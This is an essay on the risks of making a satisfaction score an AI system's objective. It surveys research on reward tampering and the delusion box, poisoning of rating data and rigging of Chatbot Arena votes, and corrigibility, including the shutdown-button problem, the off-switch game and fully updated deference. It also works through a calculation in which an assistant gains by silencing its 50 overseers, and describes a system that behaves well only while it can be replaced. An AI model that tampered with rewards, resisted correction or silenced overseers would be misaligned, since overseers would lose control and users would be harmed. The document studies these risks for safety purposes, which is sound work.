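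Nguyen objects that metrics distort our values, a process called value capture. But a simple metric also helps people make decisions, so value capture need not be bad overall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) therefore asks when maximising a proxy leaves us worse off. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives and argues that its central condition is the wrong one, because it excludes every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

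Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which maximising a proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. It holds when some good that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every achievable world with that good at its minimum would be worse than the present one. In his example, the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, the proxy counts only happiness, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Maximising the proxy leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, which is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each and a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each. A society therefore risks more by maximising satisfaction if it already has a lot of what the score leaves out.

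Neth's most practical remedy is to optimise until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether true welfare is rising or falling, not a measurement of it. But preference influence and value capture can both corrupt that sense. Bob the believer thinks his recommendations have improved, and the woman with the weekly score may think her life has improved.

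### The delusion box

A system that controls its own readings can raise its score without changing anyone. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box*, a device that sits between an agent and the world and replaces what the agent would have observed with whatever the agent chooses. They consider four idealised agents. The first maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations, and would use the box to set the reward permanently to 1. The second has a goal defined by what it observes, and would show itself the observations that count as success. The third tries to predict its observations, and would feed itself a sequence too simple to get wrong. Only the fourth, which tries to learn as much as possible, would avoid relying on the box, because it can't learn anything new from it.

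The argument about the reward maximiser is short. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that a working box exists, and r its average reward if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box earns at least P on average. Refusing earns at most P × r + (1 − P), since the reward can never exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent needs to be about 83% sure of the box if honest work earns 0.8 on average, and about 99% sure if honest work earns 0.99. Better results from honest work would delay the agent's switch away from it, but only perfect results would prevent the switch.

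Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not complete proofs. Their agents are too powerful for anyone to build and can use the box without penalty. A real system might lack the skill to tamper or find it too risky. If it did succeed, it could still lose the program that keeps the reward at 1. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, an ideal reward maximiser that can lose its program behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

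In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard answered by changing how the score is calculated. The agent first uses its observations to build a model of the world, then scores the state of the world according to that model. A plan to feed itself pictures of happy people scores badly, because the model predicts that the people themselves will be no happier. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a good answer to false readings, but it doesn't protect against preference influence, since an accurate model would show that Bob the believer is satisfied.

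### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Locks and encryption may stop a weak system from tampering, but a more capable one might get past them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs in which the system would gain nothing by tampering. They distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives.

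In their example, a robot is meant to gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for gathering rocks. A user will correct the function if the robot passes by, and the robot can also change the function itself. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then gathers both.

One remedy is to have the robot judge future outcomes by its current reward function. It then has no reason to make its future reward function give higher rewards. But if it foresees that the user's correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider a robot that plans as if its reward function will never change. This robot neither seeks nor avoids correction, so it passes the user in the course of its work, is corrected, and ends up gathering diamonds.

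Another remedy is to make the robot's goal whatever the user really intends, and have it treat the user's feedback as evidence of that. Faked evidence is useless to such a robot, but the designers must specify how feedback relates to intentions, and the robot might press people for answers they don't want to give. In a variant, the robot follows the instructions the user would have given if the robot had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. This resembles the natural shifts objective and has a similar drawback, because the robot may ignore a change of mind that its own honest help brought about.

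Under their assumptions, these designs remove the incentive. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through what the system does. A satisfaction score that people can see breaks this assumption, because the woman with the weekly score changes her behaviour in response to the score itself. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what a good reward function would be, so a robot given a bad satisfaction score will still maximise it, even if it never tampers with it.

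There is some evidence that language models can learn to tamper. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others in which models trained to exploit easy loopholes later tampered with their own reward without being trained to. Williams and colleagues note that this happened only in very rare cases, after a carefully designed series of training tasks.

### The signal and what it stands for

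Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even a very intelligent system could never establish from its observations that its goal is people's satisfaction and that the reward is only a sign of it. Suppose people send a high reward whenever they are satisfied. Everything the system has seen so far would fit both the hypothesis that its goal is their satisfaction and the hypothesis that its goal is the arrival of the reward. It could test the two by making the reward arrive when nobody is satisfied. The test would produce a high reward, as the second hypothesis predicts.

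Cohen and colleagues need several assumptions to conclude that this ambiguity would lead to tampering. The system must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of experiments sensibly. It must have no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended, and the experiment must have only minor drawbacks. It must be physically possible to interfere with the reward, and the system must be able to outwit anyone who tries to stop it. Given such assumptions, they conclude that a sufficiently advanced system would also compete with people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. More resources would let it guard its reward a little more securely.

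The assumption about built-in preferences now looks weaker than the others, because language models learn human concepts before reward training and may well favour the intended hypothesis.

A more radical criticism, raised in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Training uses rewards to adjust a network, which may end up pursuing other things that happened to earn rewards during training. A person can be sure that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse it, because he cares about his children and knows addiction would weaken that care. A trained system might refuse to tamper for similar reasons.

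This criticism weakens the claim that every advanced system trained on rewards will tamper, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to make satisfaction the objective. If the network pursues whatever happened to earn rewards during training, its designers have not given it satisfaction as a goal and may not know what goal it has. And the criticism does not apply to a system built to search explicitly for plans with the highest predicted reward.

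### Asking the system what happened

A capable system might know that it had misled a user or that a reading was false, so designers could try asking it. But training it to answer truthfully is hard, because designers can grade its answers only when they know what happened. On those questions, a system that reports what it believes would score as well as one that reports what people would conclude from the evidence they have. The two would answer differently when the evidence misleads people but not the system, which is when designers need the truth. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report what it believes *eliciting latent knowledge*.

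Everitt and colleagues show that rewards based on a system's beliefs could prevent tampering with its inputs, but only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One system might represent 90% confidence that a user is well as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first system would interpret the second as 90% confident that the user is not well. Further training could also switch a system from the first representation to the second.

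Williams and colleagues give a reason to distrust a system's own account of its behavior. They had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying to users with personal problems. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. When models were asked afterwards to justify such replies, they tended to rationalize them as harmless. The researchers had not trained the models on written reasoning, so they suspect that the habit of justifying bad advice to users had spread to the models' reasoning. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

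Even if the system answered honestly, it could report only what it had reason to find out. An assistant trained only to predict ratings might not have worked out whether the mole was cancerous, because knowing this would not have helped it predict the rating of 10 it received that evening.

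## Can outsiders corrupt the measure?

Even if the assistant never manipulates its users or its records, other people can send it false ratings. Few would bother while the average rating matters only to the company's product team. If that average steered a powerful system, many people would have a reason to distort it, and some would have the money to do it well.

### Who would want to distort the score?

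Individuals might lie to get more help. If the system gives extra weight to unhappy people, as Hibbard wanted, a man whose satisfaction is 7 has a reason to report a 2. He may gain a lot if the system uses his own score to decide what to do for him, but almost nothing if his score only counts toward an average of ten million users, which he can move by at most a millionth of a point.

Companies would have more at stake. A firm whose products the system recommends could pay for good ratings, and a rival of the system's developer could pay for bad ones. A saboteur, such as a hostile state, might only want the system to make bad decisions.

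Governments have the motive and opportunity to corrupt a measure of happiness, and voters may too. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, think a national happiness index works reasonably well until a government makes it its main goal. After that, left-wing voters under a right-wing government could understate their happiness to punish it, and right-wing voters could overstate theirs to support it. They would risk at most a bad conscience, because nobody can check their answers. Nobody could know beforehand which way these lies would move the index.

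A government could raise a happiness index without asking anyone to lie, by leaving prisoners out of the survey and including tourists, or by following up on missing answers only in prosperous areas. A less scrupulous government could coach people on what to say or alter their answers. Frey and Gallus base their argument on governments' incentives and their record of manipulating figures for debt, unemployment and inflation, but give no example of a government that falsified a happiness survey.

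The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the general pattern in the 1970s. According to *Campbell's law*, the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which are a good sign of achievement until raising the scores becomes the purpose of teaching. Campbell's law overlaps with Goodhart's law, but it concerns people who have an interest in the result, whereas Goodhart's can apply even when no one is dishonest.

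### Why no rule makes honesty pay every time

Designers would like a rule for combining answers under which nobody can gain by lying. Such a rule is *strategyproof*. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite showed independently, in 1973 and 1975, how little room there is for one. Their theorem, a close relative of Arrow's, concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and pick a single winner. The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) define two of its conditions, unanimity and strategyproofness. In full, the theorem assumes that:

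- at least three options can win;
- people may rank the options in any order;
- if everyone puts the same option first, the rule picks it (unanimity);
- nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit (strategyproofness).

The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, which always pick the favourite of one particular person.

Collecting ratings instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard also proved a more general theorem that covers procedures in which people give ratings. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, someone's best answer will sometimes depend on what other people say.

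Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of how someone can gain by lying when a system adds up people's valuations. Suppose Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about accuracy. One reply offers 0.5 of each, and another offers 0.75 of humour and no accuracy. Honest valuations add up to 1 for the first reply and 0.75 for the second, so the system picks the first. But if Ana pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes humour, the first reply's total falls to 0.5 and the system picks the second. Ana's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

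One way to give everyone a reason to be honest is to pick a person at random and do what that person wants, but the system then ignores compromises that would suit nearly everybody. Another is to choose the median of people's preferred options, which works if the options lie on a scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite.

### What the median protects

Suppose ten people say how talkative the assistant should be, from 0 to 10, and each wants the setting as close as possible to their own ideal. The ideal is 5 for nine of them and 6 for the tenth. If everyone is honest, the mean is 5.1. If the tenth person reports 10, the mean rises to 5.5, which is closer to her ideal. The median is 5 whatever she reports.

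More generally, a person whose ideal is above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which would push the result further from her ideal. The median is therefore strategyproof if each person has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. (With an even number of people, the rule has to take one of the two middle answers instead of averaging them.)

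This guarantee is weaker for satisfaction than it sounds, because it gives people a reason to be honest about the result they want, which may have nothing to do with how satisfied they are. A man whose satisfaction is 6 may want the published score to be as high as possible, in which case his best answer is 10. The median doesn't prevent this, but it limits the damage, since one person can move it no further than the next answer in ranked order.

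The median can also stay the same when many people suffer. If ten people are all at 5 and four of them fall to 0, the mean drops to 3 but the median stays at 5. A system that maximised the median could neglect almost half the population, which is nearly the opposite of what the mother does in Hibbard's example, where she attends to the child in need.

False accounts can set the median to any value once they outnumber the real ones, and they can shift it long before that if honest answers are spread out. Suppose honest answers roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and a fifth of all accounts are false. If the false accounts all report 10, the mean and the median both rise by about 0.6. If they all report 0, the mean falls by 1.4 and the median by about 0.6. In this case the median resists false low scores better than the mean does, but it has no advantage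 against false high scores, because the top of the scale already limits how far they can raise the mean.

### What false votes can do

The best evidence on vote manipulation comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people see replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. The site ranks the chatbots from these votes, using the same formula that developers use to train reward models. Companies have an incentive to cheat because a high rank brings them publicity and helps them raise money.

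Three groups of researchers have used simulations to estimate how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. None of them altered the live ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, and Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used about 1.7 million past votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000.

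| Study | False votes | As a share of real votes | Effect on a chatbot's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Usually under 1,000 | Under 0.1% | One place, near the top |
| Huang and colleagues | About 3,100 | 0.2% | From fifth to first |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 | About 1% | About ten places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000 | Under 2% | Two or three places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10% | Up to 20 places |

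These figures assume that the attacker can usually tell which chatbot wrote a reply, and the result from Min and colleagues assumes that the attacker always can. The figures also leave out the conversations in which the target chatbot doesn't appear. Any one chatbot appears in few comparisons, so the 3,100 votes in the second row would take about 206,000 conversations. Min and colleagues found that an attacker could save effort by also voting on other chatbots, since those votes affect the target's rank too. The ranking therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

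Fleisig and colleagues found ways to raise a chatbot's ranking even if people judge every answer honestly. Adding questions in a language where the chatbot does well, such as Hungarian or Croatian, could raise it by up to 15 places. Adding copies of other chatbots to the ranking could also raise it by up to 15 places, and doing both could raise it by up to 45. A government could similarly inflate its measured satisfaction by surveying only its happier citizens.

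### Poisoned ratings

False ratings can change a model's behavior, as well as rankings, if developers train the model on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a malicious user who could only write prompts and rate replies. The researchers trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine testing might not have revealed the problem.

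In a similar test with false financial news, training on 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of times the model chose the false story from 34% to 73%. The number of malicious ratings mattered much more than their share of the total. On the leaderboards, by contrast, Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of real ones.

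Every honest rating in an average dilutes the false ones, but an honest rating of a recipe does nothing to correct what a model has learned about the stock market. It would take about 130,000 false zeros to lower the average of ten million ratings from 7.8 to 7.7. Far fewer false ratings might change what the assistant tells people about one obscure medicine.

The danger is smaller than the multiple-choice results suggest. When the model answered freely, the false facts did not appear at ordinary volumes of malicious ratings, and they appeared in only 16% of answers even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of answers after just 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and could not test the safeguards of commercial systems.

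### What defences cost

One defence is to check that each account belongs to a real person, which makes false accounts more expensive, especially if the company also limits how often each account can vote. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous, and that a rich attacker could hire real people. Identities are also for sale. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling survey workers' identification numbers on Facebook.

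An identity check also can't show who wrote an answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants from an identity-checked panel copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but others were probably using a chatbot.

Companies can also filter out votes that follow suspicious patterns. With the best filter that Min and colleagues tried, 20,000 false votes produced a gain of six places instead of about ten. Stricter filters discard more honest votes from people with unusual tastes. In a satisfaction score, those could be the people the system serves worst.

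Random sampling is a stronger defence. Suppose 1% of the assistant's ten million users normally give ratings, and 100,000 users conspire to give it a 10. Only about 99,000 of the other users will rate it, so the conspirators will outnumber them and can set even the median. If the company instead picks 10,000 users at random and persuades all of them to answer, about 100 will be conspirators, and they can raise an average of 7.8 by only 0.02.

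Random sampling has its own drawbacks. The company must pursue people who don't want to answer, and it learns nothing about most individual users. It also needs a list of real people, because a random sample of accounts will include fake accounts in proportion to their number.

Statistical methods can limit the damage from manipulation that gets through. For example, Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong chatbots. It reduced the largest gain from adding copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

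Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to make training strategyproof, so that no rater could gain by misreporting their preferences. They first proved that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They then used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the possible welfare in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters, because it must either obey one rater or always choose between the same two options.

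Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median weight that raters give to each feature of a reply, such as humour or accuracy. The system then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate that fits the data. Raters can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each of them judges more pairs of replies. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the welfare lost compared with the best possible result is at most about

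√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks with more raters. The second comes from errors in estimating each rater's preferences. To keep it constant with ten times as many raters, each would have to supply a hundred times as many comparisons.

This guarantee is therefore useless for ten million people who each rate a few replies, and better suited to a small panel that judges thousands of pairs. It also assumes that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That is often false, because a reply that covers every exception can't also be short.

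### Would official surveys hold up?

Official satisfaction surveys seem to have escaped serious attack so far, partly because statistical offices usually choose respondents at random, so outsiders can't add themselves to the sample. But little depends on the results, so few people have had a reason to attack them. Chatbot Arena's operators also knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking when Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, though a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

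Online surveys are more exposed because they pay volunteers. Westwood (2025) warned in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that AI programs could corrupt these surveys. The program he built to answer surveys went undetected 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings are exaggerated.

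The evidence from real surveys is more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human. It flagged 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. However, the survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it.

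Even if these figures are right, they apply to a world where a false answer earns a small payment. People already trade identities for that, and they would presumably try much harder if the answers decided where a powerful system sent money or medical care.

Elections in two Pacific countries suggest that people learn to exploit a scoring rule when the result matters. Kiribati has used a system in which candidates earn points according to their place in each voter's ranking, a method much like the one behind chatbot leaderboards. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found tactical voting and tactical nominations there, and that both worked. The same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, where lower places earn a much smaller share of the points.

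Random sampling would keep most outsiders out of an official survey, but it wouldn't stop the government that runs the survey from falsifying the results. Frey and Gallus recommend tracking many indicators, such as unemployment, inflation and the distribution of income, because a government would find it harder to falsify all of them convincingly. For example, people would probably question a reported rise in happiness if unemployment were also rising.

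## Why might a wrong measure be impossible to correct after launch?

Designers who cannot rule out errors or fraud in a satisfaction score might still accept the risk if they could replace the score later. A system is *correctable* if its operators can notice a wrong objective and replace it. ChatGPT was correctable in April 2025, when OpenAI took only days to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users. A far more capable system might not be correctable, because it resists the change, because its operators see only good scores and notice nothing wrong, or because people depend on it too heavily to give it up.

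### Why a maximiser would protect its objective

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any system with a goal would try to keep that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It has four premises:

1. The system chooses whatever action it expects to do most for its present objective.
2. It can foresee that its later actions will depend on the objective it has then.
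3. With a different objective, it would do less for the present one.
4. It can prevent the change at a cost smaller than the loss the change would cause, with both judged by the present objective.

The system will therefore prevent the correction to its measure. Omohundro's example is a book lover whom an arsonist could turn into someone who enjoys burning books. The altered person would be perfectly happy, but the book lover has good reason to avoid the change because it would lead to burnt books.

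Suppose the assistant's company wants to replace the average rating with a measure that penalises flattery, and the assistant predicts that its average rating would then fall from 8.4 to 7.8. The replacement is a loss of 0.6 points under the assistant's present objective, even if the assistant knows users would be better off. Shutdown is usually a loss too, because a system that is switched off can do nothing more for its objective.

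The argument requires neither fear nor malice, but any of its premises can fail. The second fails for many systems because they do not look far enough ahead. It also fails for Everitt and colleagues' diamond-gathering robot, which plans as if its reward function will never change. The fourth fails for any system too weak to interfere with its operators. Bostrom also allowed exceptions to the conclusion, for instance when an agent would become a more trustworthy partner by changing its goals.

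The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that the general tendency is weaker than Bostrom's readers suppose. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that Gallow still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, but none towards preserving oneself. Clark replies that no survey of possible goals is needed, because a system is less likely to achieve any goal that takes time if someone switches it off first. Clark is right about the direction of the incentive, but the argument doesn't show its size, and Clark concedes that it "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

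A weak system with this incentive would probably not openly resist correction. Bad behaviour invites correction, so its best plan might be to behave well for as long as its operators could easily replace it. Operators would therefore see good behaviour during that time whether or not the system had the incentive.

### Would aiming at welfare be enough?

If the designers succeeded completely and the system's objective was true welfare, it would have no reason to harm people to stay in control. Clark argues that it could still have a reason to make sure nobody ever used the power to overrule it. It could do this without hurting anyone, for example by sending reassuring reports or making itself indispensable.

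Even methods that did hurt the overseers might barely lower the total welfare the system is maximizing. Suppose 50 employees can change the assistant's objective, and it serves ten million users with an average welfare of 8. If silencing the employees reduced each one's welfare from 8 to 0, total welfare would fall by 400 points out of 80 million. The assistant would recover that loss if keeping its objective raised everyone else's welfare by 0.00004 points.

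This calculation assumes that the system adds up welfare, that the harm affects only the overseers, and that the system sees no value in oversight as a way of catching its own mistakes. Clark considers the last assumption the most promising one to attack. A system that expected its overseers to correct real errors would lose something by silencing them, and the loss would not shrink as the number of users grew. Even a system that was sure of its goal would have a reason to keep its overseers if it doubted its own competence.

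### Why correctability is hard to add

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and three colleagues, set out requirements for a correctable system. It should tolerate attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair its safety mechanisms if they break, or at least report the fault. It should also pass these properties on to any system it builds.

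Soares and colleagues tried to give a maximiser one of these habits, accepting a shutdown button. Suppose a system expects 100 points if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses the button, and it estimates a 30% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone yields 70 points on average, whereas disabling it yields 99, even after losing 1 point for doing so.

The designers could compensate the system for being shut down. If a press gives it 90 points, leaving the button alone is worth 97, so it still does better by disabling the button and getting 100. If a press gives it 110, leaving the button alone is worth 103, but provoking someone into pressing it is worth up to 110. Only compensation very close to 100 works, and the right figure changes whenever the system's prospects change.

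One proposal is to set the compensation automatically, so that it always equals what the system would have expected to earn if the button were not pressed. The system is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire came loose and fixing it would lower the system's score by a hundredth of a point, the system would leave the wire loose. It could also build a successor with no button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined met all their requirements.

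A later proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Clark regards as the leading one, gives the system incomplete preferences. Suppose it could earn 70 points before a shutdown on Monday or 100 before a shutdown on Friday. An ordinary maximiser would give up some points to have the shutdown on Friday. Thornley's system would prefer 70 points to 60 if both came with a Monday shutdown, but it would not rank Monday outcomes against Friday ones, so it would give up no points to delay. Developers would still have to train a system that has these preferences and keeps them, and the design addresses the timing of shutdown but not every way the system could influence the people who decide on it.

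### The off-switch game

A different approach is to give the system an incentive to seek human judgement. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot has a plan worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can carry out the plan, abandon it for a value of 0, or let the person decide.

Suppose the assistant could cancel every subscription its users seem to have forgotten. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 to them and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. The expected values are

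carry out the plan: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

abandon the plan: 0

let a reliable person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

A perfectly reliable person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring to that person can never be worse for the assistant than the other two options.

The advantage of asking disappears as the assistant becomes more certain. If it is sure the plan is worth +10, carrying it out and asking a reliable person both yield 10. If the person wrongly stops good plans 5% of the time, asking yields only 9.5. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate at which asking is still best, assuming the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad plans.

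| Assistant's confidence that the plan is good | Carry it out | Ask a reliable person | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 18% |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% |

At 99% confidence, even a reliable person adds only 0.2 points, so a short delay could make asking not worth the trouble.

The result depends on what the assistant is uncertain about. If its objective is the average rating, it might ask an employee who is good at predicting ratings. If the employee answers that users would love the plan but be worse off for it, the assistant has a reason to go ahead, because its objective includes the ratings and not the harm. The game produces deference to people's real interests only if the assistant is uncertain about what is good for them, and not just about how they will rate the plan.

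### Assistance games and what happens when learning ends

*Assistance games* build in that uncertainty. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell made them the centre of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A person and a machine play together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine assigns probabilities to different hypotheses about what the person wants, and updates those probabilities as it observes what the person does and says.

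The machine then treats a rating only as evidence of what a user wants, as in one of Everitt and colleagues' designs. If it knows that flattery inflates ratings, it can discount a 10 that follows flattery. This is a large improvement on using the average rating as the objective.

Yudkowsky objects that the machine defers to people only while it has something to learn from them, a problem he calls *fully updated deference*. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from people, it can average over its remaining uncertainty and act on the result, so further correction has no value to it.

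In the subscription example, this can happen after just two approvals. Suppose the assistant starts at 60% confidence and consults someone who judges plans correctly three times in four. One approval raises its confidence to 82%, and asking about the next plan of the same kind is still worthwhile. A second approval raises it to 93%, and the assistant now does better by acting alone, at least if it considers one plan at a time. In about 7% of the cases that reach this point, both approvals were mistakes, and the assistant will keep making harmful cancellations without asking.

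A 7% error rate may be acceptable if the assistant's assumptions are right, but the greater danger is that they are wrong. The 93% figure is correct only if the two approvals are independent evidence. If the same misleading summary from the assistant produced both, the second adds nothing and the true figure is still 82%. A machine that wrongly treated people's errors as independent could become almost certain of a falsehood after thousands of approvals. It would then treat an order to stop as another human error. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples of this kind, in which programmers' mistakes lead a machine in an assistance game to ignore a shutdown command.

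Defenders of assistance games reply that if the machine never rules out the truth, enough evidence should lead it there, and it will usually be right by the time it stops deferring. They add that the machine may always remain uncertain, because people's preferences keep changing and there are billions of people. They also argue that a machine can check its own assumptions. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, found that a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants can do better than one that simply obeys, but can do worse if it has the wrong model of what the person cares about. The paper also explored how a robot could detect that its model was wrong.

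The first reply is weaker than it looks, because people's behaviour depends on both what they want and the mistakes they make, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A user who returns to the assistant every night may love it, or may be lonely and unable to stop, and more nights of data will not settle which. Assistance games give a machine a good reason to accept correction, but how long that reason lasts depends on assumptions that people have to get right before launch.

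### Is acceptance of correction something to train?

Many developers would say that all this has little to do with their work, because they routinely revise their systems' objectives. When a company trains a replacement, the old model cannot affect the outcome unless it can deceive the testers or interfere with the work. It is also unclear whether present models pursue any fixed objective. If they don't, the first premise of Omohundro's argument is false of them. And if training can teach a model to be polite, it may also be able to teach it to accept correction without deriving that acceptance from some other goal.

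Two companies have written this aim down. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). A model would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure, even if it succeeded at its task. This rules out trading violations for task success, the kind of exchange that caused trouble in the button example. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

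Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right. Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and could give a model bad values without the model or anyone else noticing. Claude is therefore supposed to accept correction however certain it has become. This directly addresses the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want stops deferring once it has learned enough.

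Both documents describe what the companies want, which is not evidence that their models comply. In contrived tests, some language models have acted to avoid being changed or shut down. Like any trained habit, accepting correction may not hold in situations unlike those in training. Developers can't safely create the most important such situation, one in which the system could successfully refuse correction.

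The best outside assessment of the current situation comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had concluded in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment* was low. Misalignment means that models have aims or habits their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing from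 the review.

This supports the optimists about current models, but if limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, that reassurance won't last as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This could make a wrong measure harder to correct, because operators might use a faulty system to help build its replacement, and the fault could carry over.

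### When a high score hides the error

Even a perfectly obedient system will keep optimising a wrong measure unless someone tells it to change. Its operators monitor it using the same measure it is optimising, so a serious error can look like excellent performance. People noticed the flattery from OpenAI's model within days because it was conspicuous, but the false reassurance about the mole could go unnoticed for years. If the system has also changed what people want, they may endorse the result even after examining it carefully.

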